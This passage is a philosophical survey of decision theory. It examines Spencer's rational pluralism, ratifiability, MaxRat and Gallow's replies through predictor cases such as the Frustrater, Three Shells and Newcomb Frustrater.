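Ahmed would not agree that the sure loss is harmless, and Spencer's view that both steps are rational is an intuition about a case. But Spencer uses this intuition only to reject an additional argument against CDT, so the argument from the Guaranteed Principle does not depend on it. In a similar case, Newcomb Insurance, Spencer and Wells agree with Ahmed's verdict if the agent makes a single choice among whole sequences, and with CDT's if she makes a series of separate choices.

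Rothfus has since given another reason not to rely too much on such cases. Critics say that both CDT and EDT are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that each theory's recommendations can conflict over time. According to PhilPeople, Rothfus's *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) shows that, under the assumptions about belief that make these charges valid, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has a similar problem. If so, dynamic inconsistency alone is a weak reason to replace CDT with EDT.

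### Ratifiability and Three Shells

A less drastic response to the Frustrater keeps the causal idea and evaluates each option on the supposition that the agent chooses it. An option is ratifiable if it maximizes U-value on that supposition. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable option in Newcomb's problem. The Frustrater has no ratifiable option, which is why that decision is unstable.

A theory that forbade all unratifiable options would therefore leave the agent with no permitted option in the Frustrater. Spencer takes more seriously a version that goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, and ranks the options within each group by V-value. It recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater, as he wants. It also recommends taking the left hand in the Semi-Frustrater.

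He rejects it because of a case called Three Shells, which he adapted from Brian Skyrms. An agent must choose one of three shells, and a reliable predictor has filled them as follows:

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Take B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

If she supposes that she takes B, C looks better by a dollar, and vice versa. Only A is ratifiable, so Jeffrey's rule always requires her to take A.

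But suppose she thinks the predictor is perfect, and has a credence of 0.1 that she will take A, 0.45 that she will take B, and 0.45 that she will take C. Then A has a U-value of 0.5, while B and C each have a U-value of 8.55. On the supposition that she takes A, its value rises to 5, which is still less than the 9 she expects from B or C on the supposition that she takes it.

Spencer and Wells had used a version in which A contains at most $1. They argue that the rule treats ratifiability as infinitely valuable, even though being ratifiable doesn't make an option more worth choosing.

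Spencer's own verdict depends on what the agent expects to do. If she is confident she will take A, she should take it, because she then believes the other shells are empty, but otherwise she shouldn't. Some decision theorists find this dependence unattractive, since an agent could be required to take $5 merely because she already expected to.

### MaxRat and knowingly choosing the best

More recent theories make ratifiability a matter of degree, so that being unratifiable by a dollar need not count as much as being unratifiable by a million. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, a reply to Spencer from 2024, sets out a rule for choices between two options that David Barnett, Abelard Podgorski and Gallow all accept. Write U(x | y) for the U-value that x has on the supposition that the agent chooses y:

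U(x | y) = Σ C(k | y) u(xk)

R(x, y) = U(x | x) − U(y | x)

R(x, y) measures how much better the agent would expect x to be than y, supposing she chose x. If R(x, y) is greater than R(y, x), reason requires her to choose x. Spencer named this rule MaxRat.

In Newcomb's problem, R is 1,000 for taking both boxes and −1,000 for taking one, so MaxRat recommends taking both. If we compare only the envelope and box A in the Frustrater, R is 40 − 50 = −10 for the envelope and about 0 − 40 = −40 for the box. The envelope scores higher, even though neither option is ratifiable. MaxRat therefore seems to handle both kinds of problem, as Spencer wants a theory to do.

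Spencer (2021) nevertheless rejects it in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*. He relies on a principle that Gallow calls Knowingly: if you know that you will choose an option and that it is better than all your others, you may choose it. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Spencer calls this a platitude.

Gallow illustrates the conflict with a choice between two envelopes, a and b. If Amelia's fairy godfather predicted that she would choose a, he put $1 in a and left b empty. If he predicted b, he put $2 in b and left a empty. She is certain that he predicted correctly. Then:

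R(a, b) = 1 − 0 = 1

R(b, a) = 2 − 0 = 2

MaxRat therefore requires Amelia to take b, whatever she expects to do. But suppose she has firmly decided on a, and knows from long experience that she sticks to her decisions. She can work out that the godfather predicted a, so a holds $1 and b holds nothing. She knows that she will take a and that a is better, but MaxRat still forbids her to take it.

CDT permits a in this situation, and so does the part of Spencer's theory that Gallow calls Spencer's Rule. The rule applies when one of two options has the higher U-value both now and on the supposition that the agent chooses it. If Amelia is 80% sure that she will take a, the U-value of a is 0.8 and that of b is (0.2)(2) = 0.4. On the supposition that she takes a, the values are 1 and 0. Spencer's Rule therefore requires her to take a.

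### Gallow's reply

Gallow accepts that MaxRat conflicts with Knowingly, but argues that CDT and Spencer's Rule do too. Casey also has to choose between two envelopes, c and d, and his fairy godmother certainly predicted his choice. If she predicted c, she put $1 in c and nothing in d. If she predicted d, she put a large prize in d and nothing in c. Suppose that the prize is $1,000 and that Casey's credence that he will take c is 0.999. Then:

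U(c) = (0.999)(1) + (0.001)(0) = 0.999

U(d) = (0.999)(0) + (0.001)(1,000) = 1

CDT requires Casey to take d. On the supposition that he takes d, he is certain that it holds $1,000 and that c is empty, so Spencer's Rule also requires him to take d. But suppose that Casey will take c and has good enough evidence to know it. He also knows that the godmother predicted correctly, so he can deduce that c holds $1 and d holds nothing. So Knowingly permits him to take c, but CDT and Spencer's Rule forbid it.

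Spencer could deny that Casey knows what he will do. He might say that agents cannot predict a choice while they are still making it, or that they know something only if they can rationally act on it. But Gallow points out that a defender of MaxRat could say the same about Amelia.

Spencer has a reply that would distinguish the two cases. According to Gallow, he holds that you cannot know that one option is better than a second if the second has the higher U-value. If so, Casey doesn't know that c is better, but Amelia can still know that a is better.

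In Gallow's counterexample, you know that Grant is six feet tall. You are almost certain that Emilia is five feet tall, but there is a tiny chance that a growth ray has made her enormous. If that chance is 0.001 and the ray would have made her 2,000 feet tall, her expected height is almost seven feet. Yet it seems you can know that Grant is taller, provided you can know that no ray has hit Emilia. I find this convincing as a point about ordinary knowledge, which doesn't require certainty.

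Gallow also asks why Spencer accepts Knowingly but rejects a slightly stronger principle, Knowing, which permits you to choose an option whenever you know that it is best, whether or not you know that you will choose it. Suppose Imogen must choose between envelopes i and j. If her godfather predicted that she would take i, he put $10 in j and nothing in i. If he predicted that she would take j, he put $2 in i and $1 in j. Spencer's full theory requires her to take j, since she expects $1 if she takes j and nothing if she takes i. But if she knows that she will take j, she knows that i holds more money, so Knowing permits her to take i.

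This objection is weaker, because Spencer has a reason for accepting only one of the principles. If Imogen supposed that she takes i, she would no longer know that it is better. The same lack of stable access led him and Wells to reject the $10 box in Unstable Boxes like Miners. Knowingly applies only when the agent already knows that she will choose the option.

Gallow's reply succeeds against Knowingly as Spencer uses it. If knowledge leaves room for error, Spencer's own theory violates the principle, so he cannot reject MaxRat merely for doing the same. Gallow compares such cases to insurance, which can be worth buying even if you know you won't need it.

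But that comparison explains Casey's case better than Amelia's. If Casey's credence that he will take c rises to 0.9999 and the prize stays at $1,000, the U-value of d falls to 0.1, and CDT and Spencer's Rule both require him to take c. If Amelia's credence that she will take a rises to 0.9999, MaxRat still requires her to take b, even though its U-value is only 0.0002, and a small chance of a large prize cannot explain that requirement.

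Spencer could therefore fall back on the narrower principle that you may choose an option if you are certain both that you will choose it and that it is best. CDT and Spencer's Rule satisfy this principle. Gallow notes that if Amelia is certain she will take a, her credences on the supposition that she takes b may be undefined, so MaxRat may give no verdict on her choice. MaxRat would then not violate the narrower principle, but only because it would not imply that she may take the envelope she is certain is better.

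## How rational pluralism works and where it fails

Spencer wants a theory that recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, he argues that most decision theorists are wrong to accept rational monism, the view that maximizing the same quantity always makes a choice rational. CDT is monism about U-value, and EDT is monism about V-value. According to rational pluralism, the quantity differs between decisions.

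Philosophers use "pluralism" in different senses. Bales, in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism* (2018), argues that "rationally permissible" is indeterminate, and that CDT and EDT are two ways of making it precise. Spencer thinks there is always a definite answer about what an agent may rationally choose, and that in Newcomb's problem the answer is to take both boxes.

### Why no independent quantity works

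Spencer calls a quantity independent if how it ranks any two things doesn't depend on what else is around. Height is independent because if Ann is taller than Bob, she is still taller after Carol leaves the room. U-value and V-value are also independent, and so are the quantities in almost every other monist theory.

Spencer's proof that none of them can be right uses a case called the Semi-Frustrater. Using the right hand always pays $5 more, but Spencer thinks the agent should use her left because the predictor is bad at foreseeing left-handed choices. The proof supposes that maximizing some independent quantity Q is what makes choices rational.

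1. Reason requires the left hand, so pressing white with the left hand has a higher Q-value than pressing white with the right.
2. Now remove the black button and its box from her options, so that she can only press white, with either hand. Because Q is independent, the left hand still has the higher Q-value.
3. But the right hand now pays more than her only alternative, wherever the $100 is. Reason therefore requires the right hand, so Q gives the wrong answer.

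The smaller decision is just another Newcomb problem. Using the left hand is good news about the white box, but it costs $5 and does nothing to fill the box. (The case does need some care, since it is trivial to predict which button she will press when there is only one. The proof assumes that her choice of hand is still evidence about what is in the white box.)

The result also threatens the usual defence of expected value theories, which relies on representation theorems. These theorems show that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions acts as if she were maximizing a particular quantity. The conditions in all the familiar theorems imply that a permissible option stays permissible when other options disappear. If Spencer is right about the Semi-Frustrater, that principle is false.

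A monist can still choose a quantity that depends on the alternatives. Spencer shows, for example, how to turn Jeffrey's rule about ratifiable options into one:

J(a) = arctan(V(a))/π + ½ if a is ratifiable, and arctan(V(a))/π − ½ if it is not

The arctangent maps every V-value into a range of width 1, so every ratifiable option scores above 0 and every other option below 0. Three Shells is a counterexample to J, but some other quantity of this kind is bound to fit all the cases, because you could assign 1 to every rationally permissible option and 0 to the rest. Counterexamples alone therefore cannot refute monism, and Spencer mainly objects that nobody could explain why maximizing something like J should matter.

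### The best quantity that can guide

Spencer's own explanation starts from consequentialism, the view that only the realization of value fundamentally matters. Maximizing actual value makes an option objectively permissible, because actual value is the best quantity to maximize. But agents often cannot tell which option maximizes it. So Spencer proposes that an option is *rationally* permissible because it maximizes the best quantity that can guide the agent on that occasion.

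To say which quantity is best, he gives each one a score. In a particular decision, the score of Q is the actual value that the agent expects to get from an option that maximizes Q:

S(Q) = Σ C(k) × (the average of u(ak) over the options a that maximize Q if k is true)

In Boxes like Miners, actual value scores 10, because in each state an option that maximizes it pays $10. U-value scores only 9, because the middle box always maximizes it. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, U-value scores 501,000 and V-value scores 500,000.

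A quantity's overall score is an average of its scores across all decisions. Spencer does not know how to weight the decisions, but assumes that one quantity beats another overall if it never scores lower and sometimes scores higher.

U-value then scores higher than nearly every other quantity that depends only on the agent's beliefs and desires. The same options maximize such a quantity whichever k is true, so its score is the average U-value of those options. That average can't exceed U-value's own score, which is the highest U-value of any option. The only quantities that tie with U-value are artificial, such as one that only the leftmost of the options with the highest U-value maximizes. Spencer excludes these by requiring that a losing option still lose after a small enough change in the utilities. The leftmost rule violates this requirement because even the smallest improvement to a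 tied option further right makes that option the winner.

A defender of EDT could object that the scoring method already favours CDT because it weights payoffs by unconditional credences. Spencer responds by challenging the defender to find a plausible method by which V-value beats U-value but never beats actual value. He has not found one, and he thinks that nothing should beat actual value.

Spencer thinks a quantity can guide an agent only if she can choose an option because it maximizes that quantity, which requires stable access to the quantity. If every quantity that depends only on her beliefs and desires could guide her, CDT would follow.

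An ideal agent always knows which options currently maximize U-value, so U-value can guide her whenever some option *stably* maximizes it, meaning that the option still maximizes U-value on the supposition that she chooses it. There is such an option in stable decisions like Newcomb's problem, but not in unstable ones like the Frustrater.

Agents who are not ideal may have no access to U-value at all. In a case called the Fire, for example, a firefighter has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door has a U-value of 9, and that one of the other two doors has a U-value of 10 and the other 0, but she doesn't remember which is which.

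She should go through the middle door, even though she is certain it does not maximize U-value. Spencer suggests she should maximize her expectation of U-value, which is 9 for the middle door and 5 for each of the others. You could build a similar case for most other quantities by making the agent unsure which option maximizes them. This is perhaps his most persuasive argument for pluralism because it doesn't depend on intuitions about predictors. But a monist who only wanted a theory of ideal agents could accept the argument.

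### From U-value to V-value

Spencer constructs a series of quantities between U-value and V-value to guide an ideal agent when U-value cannot. V-value is the obvious candidate for this role, since any option that maximizes it does so stably, but Spencer thinks the step from U-value to V-value is too big.

He treats each dependency hypothesis as a full description of the laws of nature and of history up to the moment of choice, leaving out anything the agent controls. Removing the most recent slice of history gives a coarser set of hypotheses. Removing more slices gives coarser sets still, until only the laws are left, and finally the laws go too. For each set Kj, with the sum running over every k in it:

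Uj(a) = Σ C(k) V(ak)

Here V(ak) is the payoff the agent expects, supposing that k is true and she chooses a. With the full hypotheses, k and a settle the payoff, so the quantity is U-value. When nothing is left in them, it is V-value. The quantities in between hold the earlier past fixed but treat her choice as evidence about what happened after that.

Spencer's rule is to start with U-value and move along the series to the first quantity that some option stably maximizes. Only options that stably maximize that quantity are rationally permissible.

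In Newcomb's problem, the search ends immediately because taking both boxes stably maximizes U-value. Taking one box would rank highest further along the series, but the search does not get that far.

In the Frustrater, the predictor acted yesterday. As long as the hypotheses include the prediction, they determine what is in each box, and the result is the same as for U-value: at least one box beats the envelope, but neither does so stably. Once the hypotheses no longer include the slice containing the prediction, they specify only how reliable the predictor is. Each box is then worth about 0, and the envelope is worth 40 whatever she supposes about her choice, so she is rationally required to take the envelope.

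The rule also gives the verdicts that Spencer wants in the Semi-Frustrater and Three Shells. But a simpler theory, which uses U-value in stable decisions and V-value in unstable ones, gives the same answers in all these cases. Spencer describes the Meta-Frustrater to distinguish his theory from this simpler one.

The agent again chooses between two boxes, with $5 extra for using her right hand, but now one of two minions tries to keep her from getting the $100. One minion is 90% reliable and the other 50%, whichever hand she uses. Two days ago, a very reliable predictor assigned her the more reliable minion if it expected her to use her right hand, and the less reliable one if it expected her to use her left. Yesterday, that minion predicted which box she would choose and put the $100 in the other.

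| | Better minion | Worse minion |
|---|---|---|
| Right hand | $15 expected | $55 expected |
| Left hand | $10 expected | $50 expected |

Using the left hand has the higher V-value, 50 to 15, as in the Semi-Frustrater. But it only gives her evidence that she has the worse minion, and it costs her $5 whichever minion she has. Spencer thinks she should use her right hand, and his rule gives the same answer because the hypotheses left after removing yesterday's history still specify the minion.

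Spencer admits that intuitions about such a complicated case are not always clear, and that his rule recommends the left hand if the minions make their predictions *before* the other predictor does. He is unsure whether that recommendation is wrong. If it is, he would keep the series but order it by how easily each fact could have been different, instead of by time.

### What the simulation does and does not support

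For Spencer's rule to follow from his general idea, each quantity in the series must score higher than the ones after it. He supports this with a computer simulation of 15,000 random decisions, each with four options and 16 dependency hypotheses. The simulation assigned random probabilities, and random utilities between 0 and 100, to the 64 combinations. In each decision, Spencer recorded the U-value of the option that maximized each of five quantities. The averages, with U-value set to 1, were:

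| U | U1 | U2 | U3 | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9778 | 0.9685 | 0.9651 | 0.9642 |

The scores fall at every step, as Spencer predicted, although more than half of the fall comes at the first step and U3 is barely better than V. He says this supports the ranking but does not prove it. The simulation gave every random decision equal weight, and different weights could produce a different order.

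His rule also assumes that the best quantity that can guide an ideal agent is always in the series. He calls this assumption speculative. The simulation compared only quantities in the series, so it could not test the assumption.

A quantity designed around the Frustrater gives a reason to doubt the claim. Suppose it agrees with U-value in every decision except those very like the Frustrater, where box A always has the highest value. Because it almost never departs from U-value, its overall score should be higher than U1's. In the Frustrater, box A stably maximizes it, so it also meets Spencer's condition for guidance. By his own standard, the agent should then take box A. To avoid this conclusion, he has to exclude quantities made to order for particular cases, and his requirement about small changes in utility does not seem to be enough.

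### Newcomb Frustrater

The best-known objection to rational pluralism comes from Spencer himself. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine two simpler decisions:

- In Newcomb Envelope, the agent can take an envelope for free or pay $20 for it. It contains $40, plus another $40 if a reliable predictor expected her to pay.
- Doubled Frustrater is the Frustrater with $200 in the boxes instead of $100. The envelope still contains $40.

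In the combined case, Newcomb Frustrater, the agent can take box A, box B or the envelope, or pay $20 for the envelope. One predictor distributes $200 between the boxes to frustrate her, putting $100 in each if it predicts she will end up with the envelope. The other adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicts she will pay.

| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected free envelope | Expected her to pay |
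|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope for free | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay $20 for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

With perfect predictors, the V-values are 0 for each box, 40 for the free envelope and 60 for paying, so EDT recommends paying. At least one box always has a U-value at least 60 higher than the free envelope's, so CDT recommends taking a box. Borchert and Spencer think that anyone who shares Spencer's intuitions about the two original problems should take the envelope for free.

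No weighted average of the two values gives this result. If V-value gets more than half the weight, paying wins, because it is 20 better by V-value and 20 worse by U-value. If V-value gets half the weight or less, a box wins, because it is 40 worse by V-value but at least 60 better by U-value.

Spencer's theory recommends paying $20 for an envelope that the agent could have for free. As long as the hypotheses specify where the $200 is, a box ranks highest, but not stably. If the two predictors act at the same time, removing one prediction from the hypotheses also removes the other. The hypotheses then no longer fix how much is in the envelope, so paying looks better because it is evidence that the envelope contains more money.

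### Gallow's theory and the three claims

The case is also a problem for Gallow, whose rule for two options Spencer rejected under the name MaxRat. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* (2020) develops this rule into a full theory. Gallow thinks that an agent should ignore news about what the world has already provided, but not news about how much her choice would improve it. With R(x, y) again measuring how much better than y she would expect x to be if she chose x, the theory compares options by:

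N(x, y) = R(x, y) − R(y, x)

If N(x, y) is positive, the agent has a reason to prefer x to y. With three or more options, these reasons can form a circle. In one of Gallow's examples, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Gallow's solution, modelled on a voting method, accepts the strongest preferences first and drops any that would complete a circle. The agent therefore ranks P above Q and Q above R.

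Newcomb Frustrater contains no circle. Each box beats the free envelope by 20 and beats paying by 60, so the theory recommends taking a box.

Borchert and Spencer argue for the free envelope from three claims:

1. If it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it is also rational not to pay in Newcomb Envelope.
2. If the envelope is a rational choice in the Frustrater, it remains one in Doubled Frustrater.
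3. If the free envelope is a rational choice in both Newcomb Envelope and Doubled Frustrater, it is also one in the combined case.

The claim about Newcomb Envelope is hard for a two-boxer to deny, because paying is always $20 worse and cannot change what is in the envelope.

Gallow's theory conflicts with the claim about doubling. If the agent supposes that she takes a box, she expects $40 less than the envelope would give her. If she supposes that she takes the envelope, she expects to miss out on $10 in the Frustrater and $60 in Doubled Frustrater. So:

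Frustrater: N(box, envelope) = −40 − (−10) = −30

Doubled Frustrater: N(box, envelope) = −40 − (−60) = 20

The recommendation changes from the envelope to a box once the boxes together hold more than $160. Borchert and Spencer find this odd, because the boxes are no less frustrating than before, and whichever one she takes will still be empty.

Gallow could reply that the size of the prize ought to matter, as it does in EDT when the predictor is imperfect. The predictor has to be right more than 80% of the time to guarantee that the envelope has the highest V-value in Doubled Frustrater, compared with 60% in the Frustrater. But this reply does not help when the predictor is perfect, since then nobody who takes a box gets anything.

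Spencer's theory conflicts instead with the claim about combining the two decisions. He could point out that he has never thought verdicts about smaller decisions automatically apply to larger ones. In the Semi-Frustrater, the right hand is the rational choice when only the white button is available, but not when both buttons are.

But the left hand there exploits a real weakness in the predictor, whereas paying $20 only gives the agent good news about an envelope that is already filled. Spencer rejected the left hand in the Meta-Frustrater for just this reason, so he can't easily deny the claim about combining.

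His theory's recommendation also depends on timing. Suppose the predictor who rewards paying acted two days ago and the frustrating predictor acted yesterday. Suppose also that the frustrating predictor is reliable whatever the other predicted. If we remove yesterday's history from the hypotheses, they still fix the $40 bonus but not the location of the $200. The free envelope stably maximizes the resulting quantity, so the theory correctly recommends it.

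This does not remove the counterexample, since the theory still recommends paying if the predictions happen together or in the opposite order. If anything, it makes the theory look worse, because the order makes no difference to what she can win or how likely she is to win it. Borchert and Spencer make a similar point with a variant in which the U-values and V-values are the same but Spencer's theory recommends the free envelope. Ordering the series by how easily facts could have been different would help only if there were a reason to treat the prediction about paying as more fixed than the other.

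### Rejecting the starting intuitions

One can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the intuitions that lead to it. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the envelope in the original Frustrater appeals to people because it is safe. He uses philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent gives the chance of a better outcome less than its full weight, for example by squaring that chance.

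Suppose that her credence is 0.25 that A holds the $100, 0.25 that B does, and 0.5 that each holds $50. She has a 0.75 chance of getting at least $50 from a box and a 0.25 chance of getting another $50, so a box is worth:

(0.75² × 50) + (0.25² × 50) = 31.25

This is less than 40, so a risk-averse version of CDT recommends the envelope. Solomon does not say whether such caution is rational. Defenders of CDT can accept the intuition if the caution is rational and dismiss it if not.

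The same calculation applies to Newcomb Frustrater. An agent who squares the chances always prefers one of the boxes to the envelope, but an agent who cubes them may not. If she thinks A and B are equally likely to hold the $200, each box is worth 0.5³ × 200 = 25 to her. The free envelope is worth 40, and paying is always worth 20 less than the free envelope.

So a sufficiently cautious follower of CDT can take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the envelope in the Frustrater, and the free envelope in Newcomb Frustrater. Neither Spencer's theory nor Gallow's allows this combination. But she can make these choices only while she has the right credences. If she becomes confident that she will take the free envelope, she will also be confident that each box holds $100, and will want a box instead.

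Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by arguing that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not then tell whether she was the real agent or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice does affect what goes in the boxes, CDT would recommend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. If Neal is right, the U-values above are wrong for nearly perfect predictors, because those values are calculated as if the agent's choice had no effect on what goes in the boxes.

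But the predictors in Newcomb Frustrater do not have to be nearly perfect. If both are right 90% of the time, paying has a V-value of 56, the free envelope 44 and each box at most 24, so Spencer's theory still recommends paying.
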